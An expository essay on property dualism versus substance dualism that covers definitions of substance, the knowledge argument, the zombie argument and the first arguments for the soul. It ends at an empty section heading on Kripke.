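# Property dualism, substance dualism and what persons are

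## Substances, properties and the two kinds of dualism

In the philosophy of mind, dualism is the view that the mental and the physical are both real and fundamentally different, neither being a form of the other. It is one answer to the mind-body problem. A human being has a weight, a shape and a position in space, as a stone does, but also has pains, beliefs and desires, which nobody attributes to stones. The problem is to explain how one creature can have both sorts of characteristic, and how the two affect each other as closely as they seem to. Physicalists, also known by the older name materialists, answer that everything concrete (as opposed to abstract objects such as numbers) is physical or constituted by the physical, including minds. Idealists hold that matter is fundamentally mental.

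Dualists disagree about how much is non-physical. Property dualists claim only that some mental properties, such as the hurtfulness of a pain, are something over and above the physical. Substance dualists claim in addition that the thing which has the pain is itself immaterial, wholly or in part. The difference also matters in debates about abortion, unconsciousness and death, where writers regularly accuse one another of "dualism", often without saying which kind they mean. Neither kind is by itself an account of what a person is. Keeping these matters apart requires a fairly exact understanding of the words "property" and "substance".

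### Properties and their bearers

A property is a way a thing is, such as weighing 70 kilograms or being in pain. The thing that has the property is its bearer. As Zimmerman (2005) points out in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, many different things can share a property, such as having the same weight or being in pain. An elephant is a bearer. Many animals can be grey, but there is only one of this elephant, and it is not a feature of something else.

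Grammar alone does not establish that last claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substance* points out that instead of saying there is an elephant in the room, someone could say that the room is "elephant-ish", which would make the elephant look like a property of the room. The natural reply is that the elephant could leave the room and still exist, whereas its shape could not leave without it. So the distinction between things and their properties seems to rest on what depends on what, and the best-known definition of substance starts from there.

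### Two definitions of substance

In everyday English, a substance is a kind of stuff, such as glue. The older, philosophical use goes back to Aristotle's *Categories*, where the examples are an individual man and an individual horse. Later philosophers drew two main definitions from that tradition.

In his *Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes defines a substance as a thing that does not depend on any other thing for its existence, and so can exist by itself. (Strictly, he thought only God meets this standard, so he allowed that created things count if they depend on nothing except God.) Weir (2024), in *Property Dualism Implies Substance Dualism*, uses the size of a desk to explain why properties fail the test. We can think about the desk's size while ignoring its shape, colour and density, but the size could not exist on its own, because anything with a size also has a shape. Weir calls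 properties "metaphysically incomplete" for this reason. A cat's smile is also incomplete in this sense, since it could not exist without the rest of the cat, whereas the cat's tail could.

One objection, which goes back to Leibniz, is that nothing passes the test, since even an elephant cannot exist without its properties. Weir and others answer that "by itself" should mean "without anything not included in it". The elephant's shape is included in the elephant, so needing a shape does not make the elephant dependent on something further. But the elephant is not included in its shape. One can subtract colour, weight and so on from the elephant until only the shape is left, but one cannot get an elephant by subtracting from the shape. This seems a good answer, though it doesn't settle which things are substances. Weir allows that a desk may still fail the test, if it cannot exist without space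 to occupy.

"Depends" is also ambiguous. A child depends on its parents as causes, yet could go on existing without them. Some scholars read Descartes as requiring a substance to be independent of causes. Another reading, which may be more popular, is that he requires only that a substance's existence not *necessitate* the existence of anything else. The second reading is the one that matters in what follows. It allows for a soul that a brain produces and ordinarily sustains, so long as the soul could in principle exist without the brain.

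On the other traditional definition, a substance is a single thing that persists through change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substance* (2004) traces this to Aristotle's remark that a substance can receive contraries, such as hot and cold, at different times. An elephant can go into its bath hot and come out cool while remaining the same elephant. A particular patch of blue on a wall cannot gain and lose a range of attributes in this way and remain what it was. Substances in this sense contrast with events and with what philosophers call bundles. Early Buddhist Abhidharma texts treat the supposed self as a stream of momentary events with no single thing running through it, and Hume similarly describes the mind as a succession of perceptions.

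Plato, Augustine and Descartes appear to have thought the mind a substance by both definitions, as a single lasting thing and as something able to exist without a body. But neither definition implies the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) gives the example of Martine Nida-Rümelin, who defends a unitary, immaterial subject of experience without holding that it can exist independently. She calls her view "subject-body dualism" to avoid confusion. Conversely, Hume wrote that perceptions "may exist separately" and are therefore substances, as far as the independence definition goes. A follower of Hume could then believe in immaterial substances that each last only a moment and belong to nobody. Weir, who cites the passage, thinks an experience without a subject is incoherent. If he is right, no such substances could exist, but the two definitions would still differ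 in meaning.

Neither definition mentions a bare substratum, so finding substrata absurd is not by itself a reason to reject substance dualism. Much of the hostility to immaterial substance has nonetheless been aimed at the substratum, the characterless support that would remain if one set aside the elephant's size, shape, colour and every other property. Locke wrote of the "supposed, but unknown support" of qualities, and a line of British philosophers from Berkeley to Russell criticised substance on the assumption that this is what the word means. Descartes seems not to have believed in substrata. He told an interviewer that the attributes of a substance, taken together, are the same as the substance. For him, a mind's capacity for thought and all its particular thoughts make up the whole mind. Weir argues that the independence definition leaves no room for substrata as a third kind of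 item alongside substances and properties. If a substratum could exist alone, it would be a substance. If it could not, it would be incomplete in the way properties are, and one might as well class it with them.

Richard Swinburne, a prominent contemporary substance dualist, uses a much looser definition than either of these, counting any particular object or collection of objects as a substance. Readers therefore have to check which sense each author intends.

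### Hurricanes, water and what physicalists can accept

The claim that mental properties are "over and above" the physical is also easy to confuse with a weaker claim that many physicalists accept.

Weir uses a working definition on which physical things are the kinds of things physics describes, together with anything they constitute. The definition is rough, since future physics will presumably describe things that present physics does not, but philosophers mostly agree about which things are physical. "Over and above the physical" means not identical with physical things, not constituted by them, and not necessitated by their existence.

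"Water" has a straightforward physical counterpart, since something is water if and only if it is H2O. A chemist could therefore in principle restate any claim about water as a claim about H2O. No single description in the language of physics or chemistry could replace "hurricane", because hurricanes differ in their make-up and a storm counts as one chiefly because of what it does. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined reduction as deriving one body of statements from another by means of laws that bridge their terms. By that standard, talk of water reduces to chemistry but talk of hurricanes does not. Jerry Fodor argued that the special sciences are full of terms like "hurricane", and Donald Davidson argued the same for psychology.

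Predicate dualism, a dualism of descriptions, is the view that mental terms are indispensable and irreducible in this way. Nobody concludes from the hurricane case that a storm contains anything beyond air and water, and Davidson held that every particular pain is identical with some physical event even though no physical term can replace the word "pain". Some philosophers also call this view property dualism, so the term can refer to either a version of physicalism or a rival to it.

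Property dualism in the stronger sense is a claim about the world. Zimmerman gives a vivid way of marking the difference. Imagine a god who surveys every world it could create and lists, down to the last particle, each arrangement of matter in which a wind reaches gale force. Joined by "or", the items on the list would amount to a monstrously long definition. It would be useless to a forecaster, but it would cover all the gales and nothing else, and its existence would show that the strength of a wind cannot come apart from the behaviour of the matter involved. Property dualists think that the god could not do this for every mental property. However complete the physical description, it would leave open whether a creature so described was in pain. In the technical vocabulary, mental properties fail to *supervene* on physical ones: two possible individuals could match in every microphysical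 respect and differ mentally. (Most current property dualists follow David Chalmers, whose version compares only worlds with the same fundamental physical properties.)

Until the early twentieth century, many people thought that life required a vital force that no arrangement of matter could supply. Biology now looks like a case of predicate dualism only. Physicalists expect the same to prove true of consciousness, while property dualists think consciousness is the exception.

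Meixner, in *Dualism*, doubts that there is a stable position between the two. He argues that if every individual pain is physical, then pain as a type must surely be physical too, and that a physicalist who denies this has become a property dualist without noticing. The objection has force against physicalists who call mental properties "non-physical" without saying more, but it depends on what "physical" covers. If the word covers only properties named in physics, then reaching gale force is also non-physical, and, as Zimmerman remarks, a dualism so easily established would be of little interest. If it covers every property that physical facts necessitate, then Davidson and his allies can agree that pain is physical and still deny that any physical term can replace the word "pain".

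### One toothache, four descriptions

Suppose a woman has a decayed molar. Bacteria have reached the nerve, signals travel to her brain, certain cells there fire, and she holds her jaw and calls a dentist. Philosophers of all four persuasions can accept all of this, but they disagree about the ache.

A reductive physicalist says that toothache is a type of brain state, just as water is H2O. On this view, every toothache is an instance of the same neural condition, and a good enough neuroscience could in principle replace the word "toothache" with a description of that condition.

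The predicate dualist agrees that a woman's toothache on a particular afternoon is nothing beyond particular activity in her brain, but doubts that all toothaches have a neural description in common. An animal with a differently built nervous system might suffer in much the same way while its neural activity was quite different. If so, no term of neuroscience can replace "toothache", just as no term of physics can replace "hurricane". Still, on this view, putting every particle of the woman in place would be enough to produce her ache.

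A property dualist thinks that the god would have more to do after putting the particles in place. There would already be decay, nerve signals, firing cells, and a hand going to a jaw, but it would be a further fact that it *hurts*. On the usual version of this view, the hurting belongs to the same thing that has the weight and the brain activity, so one living animal, or one brain, has both physical and mental properties.

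Substance dualists hold that the decay is in the body and the ache is in an immaterial soul or mind that the body affects. They disagree about whether the woman *is* that soul or is a whole composed of soul and body, but on either view, what feels the ache has no mass or chemistry.

### Crossing the two questions

These descriptions involve two separate questions: whether mental properties are over and above the physical, and whether their bearer is immaterial. Combining the possible answers gives four positions.

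| | The bearer is physical | The bearer is immaterial, wholly or in part |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental properties are nothing over and above the physical** | Physicalism, both reductive and in the form of predicate dualism (Davidson) | Almost nobody |
| **Some mental properties are over and above the physical** | Property dualism as usually understood | Substance dualism (Plato, Descartes, Swinburne) |

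The lower left cell combines property dualism proper with "substance physicalism", the claim that all substances are physical. Schneider (2009) separates these two theses in *Why Property Dualists Must Reject Physicalism About Substance*. Frank Jackson in 1982 and Jaegwon Kim in 2005 defended non-physical properties without positing immaterial substances. But property dualism proper concerns only the row, properties, and leaves the column, substances, open. Chalmers, its best-known defender, has said that he means the term to be neutral about non-physical substances. Using "property dualist" as short for "property dualist and substance physicalist", as people ordinarily do, hides the commitment to substance physicalism, which needs its own defence.

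Zimmerman explains why the position in the upper right cell is hard to hold. If souls lack the properties that physics mentions, no two souls can differ physically. But different people are obviously thinking different things, so their souls must differ mentally. Souls can therefore be physically alike but mentally different, which is the failure of supervenience that defines property dualism. Substance dualism thus implies property dualism, but there is no equally obvious argument from property dualism to substance dualism. This is the sense in which Lycan, in *Giving Dualism its Due*, calls property dualism "logically weaker" than the Cartesian kind.

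One could try to fill the cell in two ways. The first is to say that souls differ physically in a relational way, because each has ties to a different body, and that the state of that body might necessitate what the soul thinks. But then the physical facts would settle the whole of a person's mental life, and it is hard to see what the soul would add. The second is to define pain purely by its causes and effects, so that an immaterial thing could have it just as a brain could. But the inner states that played the role of pain in the soul would be non-physical, so the view would belong in the cell beneath. These objections don't prove that the original cell is empty, but a view that belonged there would be odd.

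The table's four cells are enough for most of the authors who matter here, but they simplify in other ways. E. J. Lowe held that a person and that person's body are two distinct substances, which makes him a substance dualist by most reckonings. But in *Non-Cartesian Substance Dualism* he did not insist that the person is immaterial, so the question at the head of the columns does not capture his view. Immateriality also seems to come in degrees. Descartes held that souls have no location. Other dualists place souls in space, inside the brains they interact with, and W. D. Hart credits them with a kind of measurable psychic energy. Roderick Chisholm took seriously the hypothesis that a person is a tiny physical particle lodged in the brain, though Zimmerman judges that views of that sort belong with materialism. Aquinas, for whom the soul is the form that organises a living body, is a borderline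 case. Panpsychists, who think that the things physics describes are themselves fundamentally mental, in part or in whole, do not fit comfortably in either row.

### How the labels arose, and who holds the views

Philosophers began contrasting "property dualism" with "substance dualism" only recently. According to Zimmerman, until the latter half of the twentieth century most philosophers took a dualism of properties for granted, even those who called themselves materialists, and "dualism" almost always meant a dualism of substances. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle, who rejected Descartes's view, could still describe it as the "official doctrine" of most philosophers, psychologists and religious teachers. Modern forms of physicalism began to displace it within a decade, with papers by U. T. Place in 1956 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959.

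The terms "substance dualism" and "property dualism" hardly appeared before the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they caught on because philosophers who wanted to revive dualism also sought to distinguish themselves from Plato and Descartes. By positing only non-physical properties, they could present their view as a small departure from physicalism and avoid the unfashionable idea of a disembodied mind. This strategy gave property dualism the better reputation. Zimmerman calls it "respectable", in contrast to substance dualism. Meixner, who is sympathetic to substance dualism, reports that it is "utterly in disfavour" among Western philosophers. Moran, in *The Mind Body Problem and Metaphysics*, calls this ranking of the two views both a consensus and a "contemporary dogma". Reputation is weak evidence about which view has the better arguments, and several philosophers,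 including Schneider and Weir, now argue that property dualists cannot stay as far from substance dualism as the labels suggest.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 22% accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness, against 51% for materialism and 8% for panpsychism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dualism. Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the survey and report it in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), did not offer "materialism" as an answer, so the 51% is the sum of three others: functionalism (33.0%), the view that mental states are brain states (13.3%), and eliminativism (4.5%), which denies that consciousness as people ordinarily conceive it exists. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the sum counts some of them twice. About 45% chose exactly one of the three. On a separate, more general question about the mind, 51.9%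 favoured physicalism and 32.1% non-physicalism, so a majority for physicalism does not depend on adding those three answers together.

About a thousand people answered the question on consciousness. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* shows that the options included a single entry for "dualism", which did not distinguish property dualists from substance dualists. Given the reputations of the two views, one would guess that most of the 22% are property dualists, but the survey provides no way to check.

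## The arguments for property dualism

Property dualists think that a complete physical description of the woman with toothache would leave open whether her tooth hurts. Their two best-known arguments both start from what a person could work out from such a description, and according to Weir, both depend on two claims. The first is that the physical facts do not entail consciousness *a priori*, which means that nobody could deduce the existence of experience from physics by reasoning alone. The second is that if the physical facts do not entail consciousness a priori, they do not necessitate it either. Together, these claims imply that consciousness is over and above the physical. A minority of physicalists reject the first claim. More of them accept it but reject the second, because they deny that what people can work out is a guide to what must be so.

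"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or how an experience feels to the one who has it. Philosophers call its felt qualities, such as the way pain feels or red looks, *qualia*. Neither argument concerns how the brain sorts colours or pulls a hand back from a flame, which science can presumably explain.

### Mary and the black-and-white room

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson 1982) argues against physicalism from premises meant to be acceptable to almost anyone. Jackson begins with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look alike to everyone else. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, he sorts them the same way again. Fred explains that he sees two colours where others see one, and that they are as different from each other as yellow is from blue. Scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still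 not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons then found a way to give other people Fred's visual system, there would be great excitement because people would at last find out, so they cannot have known already.

Jackson then makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world outside on a black-and-white screen. Her field is how the eyes and brain process colour, and she has learned every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson is generous about what counts as physical information. It includes the functional role of each brain state (roughly, what causes it and what it causes in turn), and anything else that follows for someone clever enough to fit the facts together. Then Mary leaves the room and sees a tomato. The argument runs:

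1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. On her release she learns something, namely what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a truth about the world, and not only about herself.
4. So there are truths about colour vision that are neither physical facts nor deducible from them.
5. If physicalism were true, there would be no such truths. So physicalism is false.

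The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists the claim about truths as a separate step, and much of the later debate is about that claim.

Jackson distinguished his argument from Thomas Nagel's 1974 argument that no amount of physical information could tell us what it is like to *be* a bat. Jackson saw no difficulty for physicalism in the fact that nobody else can be Fred. He complained that other people are ignorant of something about Fred's experience, "a property of it".

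Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. He argues that people imagine her knowing a great deal about colour, when the story requires her to know everything about it, and that if she did, the tomato would not surprise her. Nobody has ever been in Mary's position, so intuitions about her deserve some suspicion. Still, Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), gives a reason to doubt that more physics would help her work out how red looks. Physical theories describe structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change. One can derive only further facts about structure and dynamics from such theories, and how red looks does not seem to be a fact of that kind.

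Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agree that Mary changes, but deny that she learns a new fact. On their view, knowing what it is like to see red is having the abilities to imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight. Similarly, someone could know all the mechanics of a bicycle but be unable to ride one, and learning to ride would not teach them a fact that mechanics leaves out. This ability reply is attractive because physicalism is a claim about what facts there are, which is compatible with Mary gaining new abilities.

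But Mary also seems to learn about other people. In a second paper on Mary, published in 1986, Jackson imagined her wondering after her release whether other people's experiences of red are like hers. Her abilities stay the same while she wavers, so she must be wavering about something else. Chalmers makes a related point in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. An outside observer who knows every physical fact may have no idea what red will be like for Mary, and this looks like ignorance of a fact. Mary surely gains abilities, but it is hard to believe that she gains nothing else.

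Other physicalists grant that Mary learns a truth, but say it concerns something she already knew about under another description. A reader might know that Mark Twain co-wrote *The Gilded Age* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did. On finding out, the reader gains a new belief about the same man. Similarly, these physicalists say, Mary already knew about the brain state that people are in when they see red. Now that she has been in it herself, she has a second concept of it, a "phenomenal concept", which people ordinarily get only by having the experience. Chalmers, who rejects this reply, regards it as the most attractive one open to physicalists who accept that nobody could deduce experience from physics.

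Block, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, examines a problem for this reply that J. J. C. Smart credited to Max Black in 1959. When it is informative to learn that two terms refer to the same thing, the terms usually pick it out by different properties. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to Venus, but one picks it out as appearing in the evening and the other as appearing in the morning. Mary's new concept seems to pick out the brain state by how it feels. But then the state has a property that she did not know about in her room, and the dualist can again ask whether that property is physical. Saying that it is only creates another informative identity, with the same problem. Block, a physicalist, thinks the regress need not start, because a concept of a feeling can pick it out without relying on any further property. If he is right, phenomenal concepts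 are very unlike "the evening star", and physicalists must explain how they work.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

By the late 1990s Jackson had become a physicalist himself. *Postscript on Qualia* gives his reasons for having "capitulated", as he puts it elsewhere.

Jackson's main objection to the knowledge argument is about causes. Seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains a person's knowledge of what red is like when nothing red is in view. Mary's change from not knowing to knowing must therefore have a causal explanation, and Jackson is confident that it is purely physical. He combines this with the rule of thumb that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. If only physical things led Mary to her new opinion, she is not entitled to conclude that she has discovered something non-physical.

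In 1982 Jackson tried to block this line of thought with an example. A report in *The Times* that Spurs won is good evidence that *The Telegraph* reports the same, although neither report caused the other. Likewise, he argued, a belief about qualia might be reasonable even if qualia did not cause it. He now answers that people can treat one newspaper's report as evidence of another's only because they know how newspapers work, and they know this because newspapers have affected them.

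Jackson still finds the intuition that Mary learns something very strong. He explains it by saying that she gets a familiar sort of information in an unusual way. We usually have to collect and compare a good deal of information to learn a complicated fact, such as whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year. On the view Jackson now favours, sensory experience represents equally complicated facts about what is happening to us, but all at once and without effort. The information therefore seems to be about a simple, intrinsic quality. Since no physical quality fits, people suppose that the quality is non-physical. But he thinks someone with enough physical information could in principle deduce the redness of red.

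The causal argument will persuade only those who already believe that everything Mary says and thinks has a complete physical explanation. Jackson believes this, and simply remarks that the form of dualism on which minds act on bodies is false. Even for those who agree, the causal argument gives reason to think that some premise of the argument about Mary is mistaken, but doesn't identify which. Jackson's account of sensory experience does identify a mistake, but it requires the look of red to be nothing more than the information conveyed, which philosophers convinced by the original story are likely to doubt.

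### The zombie argument

Jackson also discussed an older argument in his 1982 paper, which starts from the possibility of creatures physically like us but with no conscious life. He set it aside because it rests on an intuition that some people sincerely reject. He noted that Robert Kirk had once had the intuition but had come to doubt it. Chalmers later made this argument central to the debate.

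A zombie in this sense is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experiences. Chalmers pictures himself looking out at some trees, eating a chocolate bar, with a dull ache in his right shoulder. In the same surroundings, his zombie twin's brain processes the same information, and the twin also says that his shoulder aches, but he feels nothing. Chalmers claims only that this description is coherent, as the description of a mile-high unicycle is. He does not think that zombies exist or that the laws of nature allow them.

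Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the universe, and let Q be the truth that someone is conscious. Then:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The step from the possibility of zombies to the falsity of physicalism is the least controversial part of the argument. If everything physical could exist without consciousness, then consciousness is something beyond the physical. Physicalism about our world allows for other possible worlds that have all our physics plus ghosts, so the argument needs a positive truth about our world that is false in a physical duplicate. The existence of consciousness is such a truth.

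Property dualists can make the conceivability argument without zombies. It would be enough to conceive of a physical duplicate who sees blue where the original sees red, or who for one moment sees a slightly different shade at one point in the background. Some critics find it absurd that zombies would sincerely insist that they are conscious. Even if that were a good objection to zombies, it would not apply to these milder cases.

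### Whether zombies are conceivable

Chalmers asks for *ideal* conceivability. A description is ideally conceivable if no amount of reasoning, even by a perfect reasoner, would rule it out. Failing to notice a contradiction is not enough. For example, someone might claim to conceive of Fermat's last theorem being false by picturing leading mathematicians announcing a counterexample. But the theorem is true, so this person has pictured mathematicians making a mistake.

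Analytic functionalists think that reasoning does rule out zombies. On their view, to call a creature conscious just means that it has inner states with the right causes and effects. A zombie has those states, so calling it unconscious would be a contradiction, like calling a bachelor married. Chalmers answers with an example from Ned Block, in which the people of a large nation, in radio contact with one another, each imitate one neuron and together control a robot body. A person who doubts that this system feels anything may be wrong (Chalmers suspects so), but does not seem to be misusing the word "conscious". Replacing the people with silicon chips, and then the chips with neurons, does not introduce a contradiction.

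Critics also point out that someone who believed in a vital force might once have claimed to conceive of a physical duplicate of a living body that was not alive. Chalmers replies that the vitalists really doubted whether mere mechanism could perform functions such as adaptation and reproduction. The vital force was only ever a proposed explanation of those functions, so once biologists showed how mechanism could perform them, there was nothing left to explain. Experience is different, he says, because it is one of the things that need explaining. This is a good reply to someone who agrees that there is more to experience than its function, but a functionalist does not agree and will see the two cases as alike.

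David Braddon-Mitchell's subtler suggestion is that "consciousness" refers to a special non-physical property if the world contains one, and otherwise to whatever physical state fits best. (Jackson's later view is similar, in that he thinks whether anyone could deduce the nature of experience from physics depends on what sort of world this is.) Suppose an oracle announced that the world is purely physical. People would conclude that consciousness is physical, not that they had never been conscious. If this shows what the word means, then P, together with the information that there is nothing else, entails Q after all. Chalmers, following Torin Alter, replies that people would respond this way because they already know from their own experience that they are conscious, not because they would be inferring it from the oracle's news by reasoning alone. This reply seems right, and it removes the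 proposal's main support.

Chalmers admits that the claim that zombies are conceivable rests on something like a brute intuition, though he thinks the same is true of the claim that a mile-high unicycle is conceivable. The comparison is somewhat weak, because everyone agrees on what a unicycle is, while the dispute about zombies is partly about what consciousness is.

Many philosophers share the intuition. In the 2020 survey, 1,610 respondents gave a view on zombies, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Of these, 16.4% thought zombies inconceivable, 36.5% conceivable but not metaphysically possible, and 24.4% metaphysically possible, while 24.2% gave some other answer. Something is metaphysically possible if it really could have been the case, whether or not anyone can imagine it. So about six in ten accepted that zombies are conceivable, but the largest group thought this did not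 make them possible. The question did not define "conceivable", so some of those six in ten may have had a weaker sense in mind than Chalmers requires.

### Water, pain and the step to possibility

The usual reason for rejecting the step from conceivability to possibility comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1970s that some necessary truths can be discovered only by observation. Chemists had to find out that water is H2O, but given that it is, nothing could be water without being H2O. If the lakes on another planet contained a different compound, XYZ, that looked and tasted just like water, then according to Kripke and Putnam it would not be water. So it is conceivable that water is not H2O, in the sense that reasoning alone cannot rule it out, but it is impossible. Physicalists can say the same about zombies. Perhaps pain is identical to a certain brain state, and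 a creature with that state but no pain is as impossible as H2O that is not water.

Chalmers's reply depends on two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning on which a term has two *intensions*, or rules that determine what it refers to. The primary intension determines what the term refers to in a world if we suppose that world is the actual one. Given what the actual world is like, the secondary intension determines what the term refers to in worlds that might have existed instead.

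The two rules can pick out different substances for "water". If it turned out that the lakes and rivers around us had always contained XYZ, we would say that water is XYZ, because the primary intension of "water" picks out, roughly, whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes. But that liquid is in fact H2O, so when we consider the XYZ planet as merely a way things could have been, "water" still picks out H2O, and the lakes there contain something else.

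There seems to be no such difference with "pain". The word picks out whatever hurts on either rule. As Kripke had already pointed out, a liquid can look like water without being water, but a state that feels exactly like pain is pain.

| Term | In the XYZ world, supposing it is the actual one (primary intension) | In the XYZ world, given that the actual one has H2O (secondary intension) |
|---|---|---|
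| "Water" | XYZ | H2O, if there is any |
| "Pain" | Whatever hurts | Whatever hurts |

Someone who conceives of water not being H2O is thinking of a possible world, one with XYZ in its lakes. Their mistake is to describe the XYZ as water. Chalmers argues that in all the standard examples, the scientific facts affect which description of the imagined world is correct but do not show that the world is impossible. The same reasoning applies to the zombie world. If it is conceivable, there is a possible world matching what we conceive, and the only question is whether we have described it correctly. We cannot have misdescribed it by overlooking pains that do not feel like pains, because there are no such pains.

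This kind of argument does not require Chalmers's semantics. Weir describes an alternative, due to Martine Nida-Rümelin and Philip Goff, that relies on "transparent" concepts. A concept is transparent if having it puts someone in a position to know what it is for the thing in question to exist. The concept of pain is plausibly transparent, but our everyday concept of water is not, since people had it for millennia without knowing any chemistry.

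The physical terms cause more trouble. Physics describes what mass does, such as resisting acceleration, but arguably not what mass is in itself. If so, the zombie world might contain something that plays the role of mass but has a different inner nature. That world would match ours in structure without being a true physical duplicate, and perhaps the inner nature of matter in our world does guarantee consciousness. This view is known as Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, and many panpsychists hold a version of it. Chalmers accepts that his argument cannot exclude it, and concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. A property dualist who wants to rule out Russellian monism needs another reason to think that matter has no such inner nature.

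Physicalists can also insist that zombies are conceivable yet impossible, without comparing them to water. Chalmers calls this kind of necessity a *strong necessity*, and objects that there are no clear examples. One candidate is God's existence. Some theists hold that God exists necessarily although nobody can prove it by reasoning alone, which would make a godless world conceivable but impossible. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, and adds that the example would not help physicalists much, since a necessary God would still not be physical.

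Some physicalists return to phenomenal concepts to explain why consciousness should be an exception. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin suggest that people think about brains and feelings with two separate mental faculties, and so can always imagine one without the other, even if the two are the same thing. Chalmers objects that people also think about colour and shape by separate processes, and nobody concludes from this that red squares are impossible. Explaining why we can conceive of zombies does not yet explain why they could not exist. Brian Loar compares phenomenal concepts to a walker's concept of "that sort of cactus", which may refer to the same species as a botanist's term, although the walker could never deduce this. But the walker's concept picks out the cactus by the experience it causes, so there is a possible world in which some other plant causes that experience. Loar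 denies that phenomenal concepts work in this indirect way, and Chalmers argues that the comparison then no longer supports Loar's view.

A physicalist might reply that no explanation is needed. If pain is a brain state, there is only one thing, and we don't have to explain why a thing accompanies itself. I think this is a fair point, but it assumes that pain is a brain state, which is what is in dispute.

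The step from conceivability to possibility can also be used to argue that zombies are impossible. Surely it is conceivable that physicalism is true, and so that P necessitates Q. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then it is possible that P necessitates Q. But on the standard logic of possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. So P necessitates Q, and zombies are impossible. Chalmers replies that physicalism about consciousness is conceivable only at first glance, and that ideal reasoning would rule it out. A physicalist can say the same about zombies. Neither side can settle the matter just by reporting what it finds conceivable, and this seems to be the weakest point in the argument for dualism.

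### Laws linking brains to experience

Even if the arguments succeed, the woman's toothache still starts when her nerve signals do and stops when the dentist numbs the nerve. If the physical facts do not guarantee the ache, something else must explain this regularity. Chalmers proposes *psychophysical laws*, basic laws of nature that specify which experiences accompany which physical processes. Given these laws, any exact physical replica of the woman in our world would have a toothache too. Zombies are possible only in the sense that the laws could have been different.

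Chalmers's model is the history of electromagnetism. When nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain electrical and magnetic phenomena by mechanical principles, they came to accept charge and electromagnetic forces as basic features of the world, and James Clerk Maxwell supplied basic laws for them. Chalmers thinks that scientists will have to treat experience in the same way, alongside mass and charge, although the basic features may instead be "protophenomenal", which means that they are not themselves experiences but can combine to make up experiences. He hopes that the laws for experience will be simple, but concedes that we have very little idea what they are. Unlike Maxwell's laws, they would not affect how any particle moves, which raises the worry that experience has no physical effects at all (epiphenomenalism).

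These laws separate property dualism from the familiar view that the mind "arises from" the brain. John Searle holds that the brain causes consciousness just as H2O molecules cause liquidity, and denies that this makes him a dualist. Chalmers thinks the comparison fails. It makes no sense to suppose that a replica of a glass of water, with all the same molecules in the same places and moving the same way, might not be liquid. The molecules make up the liquidity, so no further law has to connect them. But he argues that the idea of a zombie replica does make sense, so consciousness needs a further law.

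According to Chalmers, physicalists who believe in strong necessities need principles linking brain states to experiences, just as property dualists do. They cannot derive these principles from physics either, and differ only in calling them necessary. This difference may matter little to a science of consciousness, but it determines whether experience is something over and above the physical.

### What has the experiences

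If the arguments are sound, the physical facts, at least as physics describes them, do not settle all the facts about consciousness. Weir observes that the premises mention neither properties nor what has them. Jackson drew a conclusion about the special quality of Fred's experience, but did not ask whether Fred was an animal, a brain or a soul.

Chalmers calls his conclusion a kind of property dualism, but adds that it is unclear to him what a dualism of substances would involve. He doesn't adopt Descartes's substance dualism because every physical event already seems to have a sufficient physical cause, leaving nothing for a separate mind to do. This may be a good reason, but it is a claim about causes, and the zombie argument doesn't support it.

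The woman with toothache and her zombie twin are the same particle for particle, but only the woman is in pain. A property dualist can say that her brain has a property the twin's brain lacks, while a substance dualist can say that she has a soul and the twin does not. Both accounts are consistent with every premise of the argument. Weir believes that the premises favour the soul, but he needs further claims about what properties are to show this. In the traditional argument for the soul, we imagine the reverse of a zombie, a mind without a body.

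## The arguments for substance dualism

Substance dualists ask people to imagine a mind without a body. They also argue from the claim that a person's identity is all or nothing, and from the claim that experiences need a single owner. The first argument is about whether the mind could exist by itself, and the other two are about whether it is a single thing.

### A mind without a body

By the time of the *Sixth Meditation* (1641, translated 1984), Descartes has found that he can doubt whether he has a body, but not whether he is thinking. He reasons that God could create anything exactly as Descartes clearly and distinctly understands it. He has a clear idea of himself as a thinking thing that takes up no space, and of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. So God could create either without the other. Things that could exist apart must be two things, even if nobody ever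 separates them, and Descartes concludes that he is "really distinct" from his body and can exist without it. Modern versions usually replace the appeal to God with the premise that whatever is conceivable is possible.

"My mind could exist without my body" is a different claim from "my body could exist without my mind". A cat can exist without its smile, which shows that the two are not identical, but doesn't make the smile a substance. Similarly, the possibility of zombies would show that consciousness is something more than the body, but it might still depend on the body as a smile depends on a face. Only the possibility of a mind without a body would show that the mind can exist by itself.

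People can also accept one claim and reject the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a property dualist who finds zombies conceivable but thinks a mind stays the same mind over time only through its relation to a body. Conversely, a functionalist can deny that zombies are possible but accept that a ghost might be in pain, if something in the ghost played the right causal role.

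### Kripke on Descartes and on a single pain

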